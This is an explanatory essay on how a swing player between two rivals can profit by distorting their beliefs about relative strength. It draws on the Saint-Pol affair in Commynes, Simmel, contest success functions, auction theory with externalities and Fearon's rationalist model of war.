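# How a swing player can raise its price by making two rivals look evenly matched

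## Two rivals, a third party and what each believes

Two parties in conflict often bid for the help of a third that could join either of them. Warring states bid for allies, and large parliamentary parties bid for the votes of small ones. Sociologists have argued since the 1890s that the third party does best when the rivals are nearly equal, because a little help then decides the contest. If they are right, the third party has a motive to make the rivals look nearly equal whether or not they are. It can sometimes do this, because a party that talks to both sides can tell each how strong the other is.

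The count of Saint-Pol was in that position in the 1470s, between King Louis XI of France and Charles the Rash, duke of Burgundy. Philippe de Commynes tells the story in his *Memoirs* (1972 translation), which he completed in 1498. Commynes served the duke until August 1472 and then the king, so he knew the affair from both courts. Saint-Pol was Constable of France, the king's chief military officer, and the king paid for his four hundred men-at-arms. But his children and most of his possessions were in the duke's lands. From the end of 1470 he also held the fortified town of Saint-Quentin, near the frontier, and could let in either side's troops.

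In 1470 Saint-Pol urged the king to attack, promising that he could make several towns in Flanders and Brabant rebel against the duke. Commynes writes that most of what the king heard about such sympathisers was lies. That December Saint-Pol took Saint-Quentin in the king's name. When the frightened duke asked him for restraint, Saint-Pol replied that the king was too powerful to desert and had many collaborators in the duke's lands. He said the one remedy he knew was for the duke to marry his only daughter to the king's brother, in which case Saint-Pol would give back Saint-Quentin and change sides. Four years later, while the duke was besieging Neuss on the Rhine, Saint-Pol sometimes sent the king word that the duke's affairs were going well, "to frighten the King a little". In the same period he invited Burgundian troops to Saint-Quentin three times and sent them away each time before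 they could enter.

The story should be read with some caution. Saint-Pol was formally the king's officer, so he was never fully uncommitted. Commynes's translator, Michael Jones, says Commynes had a leading role in the events that brought Saint-Pol down. According to *Au cœur des Mémoires de Commyne*, a scholarly article on the affair, Commynes told the story as a moralist drawing lessons from political errors, so the motives in it are his interpretation. He had a better source for the three broken invitations, because he was the only other person in the room when Saint-Pol's brother described them to the king.

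A *swing player* is a third party that can add its strength to either of two rivals and has not yet committed to one. Its *leverage* is the most a rival would give to have the swing player on its own side instead of the other rival's. So the duke had to count both what Saint-Quentin and four hundred men-at-arms would add to his own forces and what they were doing to him while they served the king. *Closeness* is how small the real gap in strength between the rivals is. The *leader* is the rival that is really stronger, and the *trailing side* is the weaker one. The *perceived balance* is what a rival believes about the gap. Each rival has its own, and both may be wrong.

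Saint-Pol's messages did not always make his rivals look equal. Word that the duke was prospering at Neuss would have made him look a more even match for the king. But in the winter of 1470–71 the duke was trailing, with no army gathered and his towns defecting, and the message that the king was too powerful made the gap look even wider. Both messages relied on fear. A desperate trailing side might pay a great deal to be rescued, so it is not obvious in advance that a swing player should prefer rivals who think themselves evenly matched.

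### Simmel's third who profits

The case for preferring evenly matched rivals goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, who asked in his 1896 paper *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* what happens to somebody with two masters who quarrel. If he depends completely on both, he suffers, because each master demands all his service and blames him for whatever the other forced him to do. A small state between two powerful neighbours fares no better. But if he has some freedom to choose where to put his strength, he becomes the *tertius gaudens*, the third who profits from the quarrel of two others. When the two powers are equal, even a weak party can decide the contest by joining one of them. The party gains this importance because the two compete for its aid, and would not have it if they were at peace.

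Simmel made the idea more precise in 1902, in *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*. He argued that the strength a swing player needs depends only on how the rivals' strengths compare with each other, so it can be small relative to either of theirs. For example, if one rival has a strength of 100 and the other 98, a newcomer with a strength of 3 can hand victory to the trailing side. If the trailing side has only 60, the newcomer needs more than 40. Simmel used this to explain the influence of small parliamentary parties, which can set harsh conditions for their support when a few votes separate the large parties.

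Simmel noted that a swing player may profit from tension between rivals without joining a fight, as England did in the sixteenth century, when people called France and Spain the scales of the European balance and England its tongue. But he thought only a considerable power could do this, because strength held in reserve loses much of its force. The advantage also disappears once the rivals come together. He treated separately the third party that stirs up the quarrel on purpose, under the heading *divide et impera*, "divide and rule". A swing player that misreports the strength of two existing enemies falls between the two types, because it did not start the quarrel but tries to influence it.

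Simmel argued from examples and measured nothing. His rule is also a threshold, which considers only whether a newcomer is strong enough to reverse the result. A newcomer with a strength of 50 can do so at both 100 against 98 and 100 against 60, so by this rule alone the closer contest gives it no more power. Its price may still rise, depending on how much a given amount of help changes each side's chances, but working that out requires a formula for the price, which Simmel did not have. Most importantly, his rule concerns the rivals' actual strength. He comes closest to discussing belief when he remarks that a long struggle that keeps the rivals' positions in doubt raises the standing of any third party that holds steady, and he gives the medieval Catholic Church as an example.

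### Three ways to gain leverage

A swing player can change the actual balance of power between two rivals. In *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), Thucydides says that the Athenian Alcibiades advised the Persian governor Tissaphernes not to hurry to end the war between Athens and Sparta. Alcibiades argued that Persia should leave one side strong on land and the other at sea, so that its king could always use one against the other, and should let the Greeks wear each other out at little expense to Persia. Tissaphernes largely took the advice. He kept the Spartans and their allies short of money, and he kept them from fighting at sea by pretending that a Phoenician fleet was on its way. This deception about future Persian help reduced their navy's actual fighting power.

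The swing player can also improve its own alternatives without changing the balance between the rivals. Simmel contrasts the unfree men of the Middle Ages, who could have only one master, with vassals, who could take land from several lords and swear loyalty to each. A vassal was more secure against any one lord because he had the others. Similarly, in Simmel's account, English labourers long felt no need for their own party because it would have tied them to a programme, and they had more influence while both large parties had to compete for their votes.

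The remaining way is to change what the rivals believe without changing their forces. In *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, the American sociologist Ronald Burt applied Simmel's figure to the study of information. A *structural hole* is a gap between two groups that attend to their own affairs and not to each other's. Burt writes that a person with contacts on both sides can gain an advantage by moving "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted information" between them. In the five groups of managers he compared, those whose contacts were less connected to one another tended to do better on outcomes such as pay, bonuses and early promotion. This is evidence that the position helps, but his measures do not separate the gains of honest brokers from those of brokers who distorted information.

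The claim that a swing player can raise its price by making two rivals look evenly matched concerns only changing beliefs. Of the three methods, this one takes the fewest resources, because it needs no subsidy, fleet or second lord. It is also the only one that fails completely if nobody believes the swing player.

### What a report does to a belief

How far a rival should believe a report is a question in probability. The probability that a party gives to something before it receives a report is its *prior*, and the probability it holds afterwards is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

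P(close | report) = P(report | close) × P(close) / P(report)

The probability that the contest is close, given the report, equals the prior probability that it is close, times the chance of getting that report in a close contest, divided by the overall chance of getting that report.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the contest is close and a 70 percent chance that it is one-sided. The swing player then tells the rival that the contest is close. The rival believes the swing player says this in 90 percent of close contests and, by mistake, in 20 percent of one-sided ones. In 100 such contests, 30 are close and produce 27 reports of "close", while the other 70 produce 14. So 27 of the 41 reports are right, and the rival's posterior probability that the contest is close is about 66 percent. A report of "one-sided" would have lowered the probability to about 5 percent.

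If the swing player reports "close" every time, whatever the facts, a rival that knows this learns nothing and stays at 30 percent. A rival that still trusts the old error rates goes to 66 percent every time. The whole difference comes from the second rival's mistake about how the swing player reports, since it has made no mistake about anything it could see of the war itself.

A swing player can create a false belief without lying, by telling a selective truth or staying silent. A lie is a statement that the speaker thinks is false and wants the hearer to accept. Commynes's account of the siege of Neuss can illustrate all three methods. By the end, famine had brought the town to within ten or fifteen days of surrender. But the duke had lost four thousand of his regular soldiers there, and his own men estimated that the German army facing him was three times the size of his army and the English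 king's combined. Telling Louis XI that Neuss had fallen would have been a lie, and sending him no news would have been silence. Telling him only that the town was starving would have been a selective truth, accurate but misleading because it left out the duke's losses and the size of the German army.

Bayes' rule covers all three cases. In each, the rival must work out how likely it was to hear exactly this, or to hear nothing, if the contest is close and if it is not. Those likelihoods depend on what the swing player knew and how it chooses what to pass on. If a supplier of intelligence always passes on good news about the trailing side when it has any, a week without such news is evidence that there was none. That evidence is much weaker if the supplier often stays silent for other reasons. Selective truth is harder to detect than a lie because a rival that checks the facts it received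 will find them correct.

### The claim as a chain

Laid out in steps, the claim that a swing player can profit from making two rivals look evenly matched is this:

1. The closer the contest, the more a rival will give for the swing player's help.
2. A report from the swing player can make the contest look closer than it is.
3. Rivals who believe the report pay the swing player more.
4. The swing player keeps its gain after the rivals discover the distortion.

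The claim needs all four, and none of them follows from the others. The first is about real strength, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone sends a report. The second depends on what the rivals already believe and what they know about their informant. It also has to hold for the right rival. Hearing that the contest is close gives the leader a reason to worry but the trailing side a reason to hope, so a report that raises one rival's offer may leave the other's unchanged or even lower it.

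The third step is the easiest to take for granted. Instead of meeting the swing player's demands, a rival that has revised its view of the balance can arm, look for a different ally, or settle with its enemy. The duke of Burgundy did not give up his daughter. He gathered troops, took the town of Picquigny, and then sent the king a humble six-line note in his own hand, which led to a truce in April 1471. Commynes records that the truce displeased Saint-Pol. The duke later persuaded an assembly of his subjects to grant him 120,000 crowns for standing troops.

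Saint-Pol's dealings came to light. In May 1474 envoys of the king and the duke met at Bouvignes, near Namur, and agreed in sealed documents that he was the enemy of both. Whichever prince caught him first was to kill him within a week or hand him over to the other. Saint-Pol heard of the talks and sent messages to both princes, which made the king suspect that the duke meant to cheat him and win Saint-Pol over. The king withdrew, and the envoys returned the documents to each other. This gave Saint-Pol about another year and a half. In 1475 the duke delivered him to the king's officers along with papers to be used against him, and the king had him tried and executed. Commynes partly blames an insult that Saint-Pol had once thrown at one of the duke's negotiators, who never forgave it and later helped to arrange the agreement at Bouvignes.

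## When a closer contest makes help worth more

The first step in that chain is that a closer contest raises the price of help. Whether it does depends on how much each rival values winning and how much the help changes each rival's chance of winning.

### A formula for leverage

Suppose that each rival cares about the value of the prize times its chance of winning it. That gives a formula for leverage:

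leverage = V × [P(win with the swing player) − P(win against the swing player)]

where V is the value of the prize to that rival. The probabilities come from a *contest success function*, which is the economists' name for a rule that turns the strengths of two sides into chances of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rule in which only the difference in strength matters:

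P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × gap))

The gap is a side's own strength minus its enemy's, and k sets how sharply strength decides the result. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the sides are equal and each has a 50 percent chance. Hirshleifer wanted the curve to be steepest there because he thought an army gains enormously when it grows from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

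Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each rival, k is 1, and the swing player adds 1 unit of strength to the side it joins. If the rivals are level, that side goes 1 unit ahead and has a 73 percent chance of winning, against 27 percent for the other side. The difference is 46 percentage points, so leverage is about 46. If the leader is already 2 units ahead, the swing player can stretch the lead to 3 or cut it to 1, and leverage is about 22. If the leader is 4 units ahead, leverage is only about 4.

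| Real gap | Leader's chance with the swing player | Leader's chance if it stays neutral | Leader's chance against the swing player | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 46 |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 22 |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 4 |

The swing player can make the gap 1 unit smaller or 1 unit larger, so its choice always makes a difference of 2 units. Those 2 units change the chance of winning most when the rivals are level, because the curve is steepest there. The first step therefore holds in this contest. Help also has value where Simmel's rule would make it worthless. At a gap of 2, one unit cannot put the trailing side ahead, but it still commands a price of 22.

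The trailing side values the swing player exactly as much as the leader does. At a gap of 2, the trailing side has a 27 percent chance of winning if the swing player joins it and a 5 percent chance if the swing player joins the leader, again a 22-point difference. This equality does not depend on the logistic curve. If there are no draws, any increase in one side's chance of winning is an equal decrease in the other's.

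If the two rivals value victory equally, bidding can push the price to the full amount. Suppose they are evenly matched and one offers 30. The other would lose 46 if the swing player joined its rival, so it does better to offer 31, and the first then does better to offer 32. Both have reason to keep bidding until the price reaches 46. The price is lower if one rival values victory less than the other. If victory is worth 100 to one and only 60 to the other, their leverage figures at parity are 46 and 28, and the keener rival can win the bidding with a little over 28.

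### Help and the threat behind it

Only half of the 46 is payment for help. If the swing player's only alternative were to stay neutral, joining one of two evenly matched rivals would raise that rival's chance from 50 to 73 percent, which is worth about 23. The other 23 comes from the threat to join the other side. Saint-Pol had ties to both princes, so he could make this threat to either of them.

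When the two rivals are unevenly matched, they pay for different things. At a gap of 2, the leader would gain only 7 points from the swing player's help, compared with its neutrality, but would lose 15 if the trailing side got it. The leader therefore pays mainly to keep the swing player from joining its rival. The trailing side would gain 15 from the help and lose 7 if the leader got it, so it pays mainly for the help itself.

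A swing player with no believable threat should therefore not aim for exact parity. If it would otherwise stay neutral, its best customer is a side trailing by half a unit, which one unit of help would put half a unit ahead. That side would pay about 24.5.

The bidding leaves both rivals worse off than they would be without the swing player. When the rivals are evenly matched, the winner of the auction pays 46 for a 73 percent chance of a prize worth 100, an expected gain of 27. The loser pays nothing and has a 27 percent chance of the prize, which is also worth 27. Without the swing player, each would have an expected gain of 50. The swing player can therefore get the full price only if the rivals cannot pay each other to stay out of the bidding.

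The value of closeness also depends on k. If k is 0.1 instead of 1, luck decides most of the contest, and leverage falls only from 5.0 at parity to 4.8 at a gap of 4. At the other extreme, the stronger side always wins. Hirshleifer points out that the combat equations of the English engineer Frederick Lanchester have this property. Leverage is then the full 100 if the gap is smaller than the swing player's strength, and zero if it is larger. This is Simmel's threshold, and it fits his parliamentary example. A party with ten votes is equally necessary whether the large parties are two or nine votes apart, but useless if they are eleven apart.

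### When closeness is worth nothing

Other contests give a different answer. Suppose that a side's chance of winning is its share of the total strength, so that rivals with strengths a and b have chances a/(a+b) and b/(a+b). A swing player of strength s makes the first rival's chance (a+s)/(a+b+s) if it joins that rival and a/(a+b+s) if it joins the other. Subtracting one from the other gives

leverage = V × s / (a+b+s)

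Leverage depends on the rivals' strengths, a and b, only through their sum, so for a fixed total it does not depend on how closely matched they are. If the total is 10 and the swing player adds 1, leverage is 100/11, or about 9, whether the rivals stand at 5 and 5 or at 9 and 1.

The two contests differ in how much one unit of strength helps a weak side. In the logistic contest, it moves the gap by 1 whichever side receives it. In the share contest, it doubles a force of 1 but increases a force of 5 by only a fifth, and this extra effect on the weak side exactly makes up for the contest being less close.

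A swing player in a share contest would do better to make both rivals weaker, because its leverage rises as their combined strength falls. Its leverage is 20 when that total is 4 instead of 10. If the swing player can only threaten neutrality, it even prefers a lopsided contest, because the trailing side will pay more for its help. At 5 and 5, either rival would pay about 4.5; at 9 and 1, the leader would pay less than 1 and the trailing side about 8.

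The share rule belongs to a larger family that the American economist Gordon Tullock introduced for contests such as lobbying:

P(win) = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

The exponent m measures how strongly an advantage in strength carries over into an advantage in winning, and the share rule is the case m = 1. For a small amount of help s, leverage is approximately

V × s × m × (a+b) × (ab)^(m−1) / (a^m + b^m)²

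With the total a+b fixed, this is largest at parity if m is above 1, the same everywhere if m is 1, and smallest at parity if m is below 1. So the first step of the claim fails if m is 1 and is backwards if m is below 1.

*Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) estimated the exponent from real battles. It was about 0.70 for 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using numbers of soldiers, and about 3.42 for 188 engagements in the Second World War, using the ratio of the two sides' combat power. Both estimates differ from 1 by more than twice their standard errors. The next table applies these estimates to a prize of 100, a total strength of 10 and a swing player that adds 1.

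| Strengths of the rivals | Leverage if m = 0.70 | Leverage if m = 1 | Leverage if m = 3.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 30.2 |
| 7 and 3 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 9 and 1 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 0.5 |

With the Second World War exponent, a swing player earns about sixty times as much when its two rivals are equal as when the ratio between them is 9 to 1. With the seventeenth-century exponent, it earns about 30 percent less when they are equal.

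These estimates do not prove that closeness became valuable only in modern war. Headcounts leave out training, guns and terrain, and a poor measure of strength makes strength look less decisive than it is. The wartime figures may err in the opposite direction, because the historians who coded the data knew who had won each battle, as Jia and Skaperdas (2011) point out in *Technologies of Conflict*. They cite evidence that this bias is not severe, but any such bias would tend to make the exponent too high.

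### Which contests are which

Hirshleifer thought that rules based on the ratio of strengths suited battles on open, uniform ground, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He thought the logistic rule, which is based on the difference in strengths, suited wars in which the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the logistic rule, a side that commits nothing still keeps some chance or share of the prize, whereas under the ratio rule it loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. Ewerhart and Sun, in *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, likewise hold that the difference rule may be equally plausible, depending on the application.

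The price of help, though, depends less on whether the ratio rule or the difference rule is right than on whether the chance of winning changes fastest near parity. Hwang found that the ratio rule fitted the seventeenth-century battles better, but he could not compare the two rules for the Second World War because those data give only ratios. Even so, a ratio rule with an exponent of 3.42 makes help more valuable in a close contest, much as the logistic rule does.

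Some contests come close to the share rule because of how they work. The simplest example is a raffle, where buying ten more tickets has the same effect whoever was ahead. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a similar research competition. Each firm pays for a number of independent trials, and the firm with the most valuable idea wins. Since every trial is equally likely to produce the best idea, a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the trials. If the two firms have a hundred trials between them and a partner brings ten more, each firm's chance is 10/110 higher if the partner joins it than if the partner joins its rival, however the hundred are divided.

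Whether a lawsuit is an all-or-nothing contest depends on how the judge decides it. In a model that Jia and colleagues describe, a judge weighs the evidence that two parties have paid to collect. If each party's chance of winning follows the balance of the evidence, as though the judge tossed a weighted coin, those chances resemble shares. If the judge instead applies a fixed threshold and both parties know where it lies, the contest is all-or-nothing. An expert witness who could testify for either party would then be worth a great deal in a case near the threshold and nothing in a case far from it.

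Sport seems closer to the logistic case. Jia and Skaperdas report that, of three rules compared on professional basketball games, the probit rule fit best. Like the logistic rule, it is an S-shaped curve based on the difference between the sides.

Like the swing player's price, the formation of alliances depends on how the contest rewards added strength. Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, studied three players who all want one prize. Two of them ally against the third only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning roughly that two forces achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve apart. Under the share rule they do not ally, because their joint chance of winning is just the sum of their separate chances. When alliances form, the weaker players tend to join against the strongest. Skaperdas's players want the prize, whereas the swing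 player in the auction above wants payment.

In disputes between states, even the real gap in strength is hard to measure. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that the standard measure, each state's share of the two sides' combined military capabilities, predicted how militarised disputes ended barely better than random guessing. A measure they built from the same data with machine learning did about ten times better. Strength therefore helps to decide these disputes, but a simple count of resources does not show how.

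Help does not have to consist of troops, so a third party with good information and no army could be a swing player. Jia and Skaperdas summarise a study by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt of what decides battles. Attackers with an advantage in intelligence were about 26 percentage points more likely to succeed, while raising the ratio of forces by one was associated with an increase of about 5 points. Historians judged the quality of intelligence after the battles were over, so the 26-point figure may be too high.

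### Charging the side that gets nothing

The auction so far has one winner, which pays, and one loser, which does not. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how a seller can do better when a sale harms those who do not get the good. Their seller has one indivisible item. Each buyer puts some value on owning it and suffers some harm if another buyer gets it, and the harm depends on who that buyer is. In the simplest version everybody knows all the values and harms. The most profitable procedure then works as follows:

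1. The seller announces who will get the item and who will pay what, for every possible group of participants.
2. Each buyer decides whether to take part. The seller cannot charge a buyer that stays out or force the item on it.
3. If exactly one buyer stays out, the seller gives the item to whichever participant would harm that buyer most.
4. If all the buyers take part, the seller looks for the sale with the largest net gain, which is the new owner's value minus the harm to everybody else. If no sale has a positive net gain, the seller keeps the item.

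A buyer cannot escape the harm by staying away, so the alternative to taking part is the worst harm that any other buyer could do to it. It will pay to avoid that. The new owner pays its value for the item plus its own worst harm. Every other buyer pays the difference between its worst harm and the harm it actually suffers. For example, a state that would suffer a harm of 20 if its worst enemy got a weapon, and 5 if a more distant power did, will pay 15 to see the distant power get it. If the seller keeps the item, every buyer pays its full worst harm. The seller's total revenue is

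R = (sum of all buyers' worst harms) + (largest net gain from a sale, or 0 if no sale has one)

Jehiel and colleagues proved that no other procedure can earn the seller more, apart from a negligible sum for breaking ties. The seller never has to carry out its threat, because every buyer does better by taking part. In ordinary markets, however, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) found in *Strategic nonparticipation* that some buyers can do best by staying out, even though this does not protect them from the harm.

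The formula also applies to the swing player. At parity in the logistic example, its help is worth 23 to the rival that gets it and harms the other by 23. The rivals' worst harms add up to 46 and the net gain from a sale is zero, so revenue is 46, the same as in the bidding. But the swing player can now collect it either by joining one rival for 46 or by taking 23 from each and staying neutral.

If the help is information, the swing player has a third option, which is to supply both rivals. *Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (2020) points out that a seller can copy data freely but still has to consider how its buyers compete before deciding whom to sell to. In the example, each rival will pay 23 for the information if it expects its enemy to have it, so the seller again collects 46, and the contest is as even as before.

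The swing player earns the most by staying neutral when its help would hurt one rival more than it would benefit the other. Suppose that its entry would also make the war more destructive, leaving each rival worse off by 10. Its help would then be worth only 13 to the side that gets it and would leave the other side worse off by 33. The swing player could charge one rival 46 for joining its side, or charge both rivals 33 each for staying out, for a total of 66.

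Jehiel and colleagues had in mind Ukraine, which was left with 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these weapons but feared they would spread to other countries, some of which wanted to buy them. Ukraine agreed to give them up. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons, and an extra $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. Ukraine was asking for $3 billion in total to complete the disarmament.

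The payments fit the model, in which the seller keeps the item off the market and charges those who fear a sale. But Ukraine had another reason to disarm, since by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost it more than 5 billion dollars a year. Part of the American money also covered the cost of dismantling. The case supports only the part of leverage that comes from fear, because Washington and Moscow were not bidding for the missiles to use against each other. Nothing in the example suggests that they would have paid less if one of them had been much stronger.

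A seller can still charge non-buyers when buyers know their own values and the seller does not. In a two-buyer example from Jehiel and colleagues, each buyer's value for the item, and the harm it would do to the other by owning it, are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best procedure sells only to a buyer with a value above 0.75, compared with 0.5 if there were no harms. Even a buyer with no chance of getting the item pays 0.375. The seller expects to collect about 1.11, which is more than the item could be worth to anyone.

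### The seller has to keep its word

All of these results assume that the seller can commit to the procedure it announces, even if that means refusing a sale that would be profitable at the time or giving the item to a particular buyer if another stays out. Jehiel and colleagues acknowledge that carrying out such threats may not be in the seller's interest when the time comes. If buyers expect the seller to renegotiate, they will behave differently from the start, and what the seller can earn will depend on how the renegotiation works.

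Ukraine solved part of this problem by destroying the weapons, since nobody can sell a dismantled missile. *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, a later extension of the model, lets the seller destroy an unsold item or threaten to destroy it if a buyer refuses to take part. A swing player can seldom do the same. Disbanding its troops would guarantee its neutrality but leave it with nothing to sell the next time the rivals quarrel. If it keeps them, the rivals have only its reputation by which to judge its promise to stay neutral.

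Doubt about that promise lowers the price directly. Suppose a rival at parity expects the swing player to join the enemy if unpaid, and thinks there is an even chance it will do so even if paid. Paying then buys only half of the usual 46 points, so the rival should offer no more than 23. Saint-Pol's three broken invitations had given the duke good reason to calculate this way.

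## What misjudged strength does to a bargain between the rivals

The leverage formula assumes that the rivals will fight, but they often prefer to avoid the expense of war. If they agree about who would win, they can usually divide the prize accordingly. A swing player that distorts the perceived balance therefore changes both the price of its own help and the terms the rivals will accept from each other. It can also change whether they reach an agreement at all.

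### Why rivals fight when both would gain by settling

However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome at the start and avoid the losses from fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states that can work this out still go to war.

In his model, A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A will accept any share above p − c_A, and B will accept any division that leaves A with less than p + c_B, which gives

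bargaining range for A's share = from p − c_A to p + c_B

The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements that both rivals prefer to fighting. It is as wide as their two war costs added together, unless it is cut off at the point where one rival gets everything, so it exists however unequal the rivals are. In Fearon's example, two people can split $100, or each can pay $20 for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

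The result needs three assumptions. The rivals must know that there is a true chance of winning, even if they don't know the number. Neither may enjoy gambling for its own sake. And they must be able to divide the prize. Fearon doubted that indivisible prizes cause many wars, because states can add money or other issues to the bargain. As late as 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it.

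If a settlement always exists, a disagreement about strength seems the natural explanation when rivals fail to reach one. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that most wars begin with such a disagreement. *Mutual optimism* means that the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than one. If both people in the $100 example are sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of the $100 can give each of them that much.

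Fearon asked how rational rivals could disagree so badly. Patriotic feeling and the difficulty of forecasting a war can both cause disagreement, but two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If such parties disagree, the cause must be *private information*, something one party knows about strength or resolve that the others do not. Fearon's examples include the quality of troops, battle plans, the public's patience and the intentions of third states. The last example applies directly to a swing player, whose plans are part of the balance of strength.

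Private information alone does not explain a war, because each rival knows that the other has some, and both would gain by pooling it. With a shared estimate, they could see where the bargaining range lies. But each also wants a larger share and so has a motive to misrepresent its strength. If A would demand less when B announced that it was ready to fight, B would announce this whether or not it was true, and A would learn nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

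A rival can make its claims more believable by doing something costly that a weaker or less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. These signals carry a risk of war, and some strengths are impossible to display safely. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to nearly 150 percent, so they could not both be right. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it.

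The European powers generally underestimated Japan. Britain was the main exception, because it had recently become Japan's ally and knew its forces better. Rivals who cannot believe each other have a reason to listen to an outsider who knows their forces well. A swing player may have that knowledge, but if its price depends on the balance it describes, it too has a motive to misrepresent that balance.

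### One prize under six pairs of beliefs

Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the leader's true chance of winning is 0.9. War is then worth 80 to the leader and nothing to the trailing side, so the leader's share in a settlement will be between 80 and 100. The swing player makes a *public report*, one that both rivals see, that the contest is even. If both believe it, each values war at 40, and the range for the leader's share becomes 40 to 60. The range is still 20 wide, so the rivals can settle as easily as before. But if they settle at the midpoint, the false report lowers the leader's share from 90 to 50 and gives the other 40 to the trailing side.

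The swing player doesn't automatically get any of that 40. The trailing side would pay up to 40 for the deception if it knew its real position, but it believes the report too, so it thinks its own strength earns it 50 and sees no reason to pay the swing player.

The swing player can still sell its help, because the rivals divide the prize according to their chances of winning, and the swing player's choice of side would change those chances. In the logistic contest, where it adds one unit of strength, that choice is worth about 19 at the true odds and 46 if both rivals think they are evenly matched. It has to sell before the rivals sign, because once they have agreed to take 50 each and expect the agreement to hold, neither has much to gain from bidding for its help.

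If the leader knows the truth and only the trailing side believes the report, the two sides fight. The leader wants at least 80, but the trailing side values war at 40 and so will concede at most 60. The trailing side then has a one in ten chance of winning the war.

If only the leader believes the report, peace becomes easier. The leader will accept a share as small as 40, and the trailing side, which knows how weak it is, would concede all 100, so any share for the leader from 40 to 100 is acceptable to both. A swing player that wants a war should therefore mislead the trailing side, and one working for the trailing side should mislead the leader.

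| Leader's estimate of its own chance | Trailing side's estimate of its own chance | Least the leader will take | Most the trailing side will concede | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 80 | 100 | Room to settle: 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | Room to settle: 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 40 | 100 | Room to settle: 60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 80 | 60 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 | 80 | Room to settle: 60 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 60 | 40 | War |

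The rivals can reach a settlement as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.2, which is 1 plus the total cost of war as a fraction of the prize. A little mutual optimism therefore doesn't prevent a settlement. If the leader puts its chance at 0.9, the trailing side can raise its own estimate from 0.1 to 0.3 without ruling one out. A more destructive war allows larger errors. If war cost each side 25, the limit would be 1.5, and a trailing side that wrongly believed the contest was even could still settle with a leader that correctly put its own chance at 0.9.

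The last two rows of the table require *private reports*, each of which the swing player shows to only one rival. Suppose it tells each rival that its own chance of winning is 0.3. In the logistic contest, each would then pay about 24 to have the swing player join it instead of staying neutral, whereas at the true odds the leader would pay 6 and the trailing side 13. But this pessimism also triples the range of settlements both rivals would accept, so they may make peace before either pays the swing player. Something like this happened to Saint-Pol in 1471, when the duke he had tried to frighten made a truce with the king instead of meeting his terms.

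If the swing player instead tells each rival that its chance is 0.7, both demand at least 60 and they fight. Each then feels less need for help and would pay about 16 for it, but would also pay about 24 to stop the swing player from joining the enemy. A swing player that can believably threaten to join the enemy therefore loses nothing by flattering the rivals instead of frightening them, but one that can't loses a third of its price.

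A swing player that wanted both a war and a high price would exaggerate each rival's strength only slightly. If it tells each rival that it has a 0.61 chance of winning, the two estimates add up to 1.22, which is just enough disagreement to leave no settlement both would accept. Each rival still thinks the contest is close, so the swing player's leverage stays at about 44 out of a possible 46.

Private reports of this kind contradict each other, and the rivals could discover this by comparing them. They are less likely to do so because a rival that thinks it is behind wants to hide that, and one that thinks it is ahead expects the enemy to dismiss its claim as a bluff.

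### Whether two optimists would really fight

The rivals in the table keep their estimates whatever the other side does. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational rivals would revise theirs. If the enemy is also willing to fight, that is evidence that the enemy is strong, and a rival should take it into account before the war begins.

They illustrate this with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens. Going by her own die alone, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons in the same way, so if he agrees to play he must have at least a 4, and her 4 cannot win. Neither should play a 4. A 5 would then meet only 5s and 6s, so it cannot win either. Two players with 6s would only tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays,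 whatever they roll.

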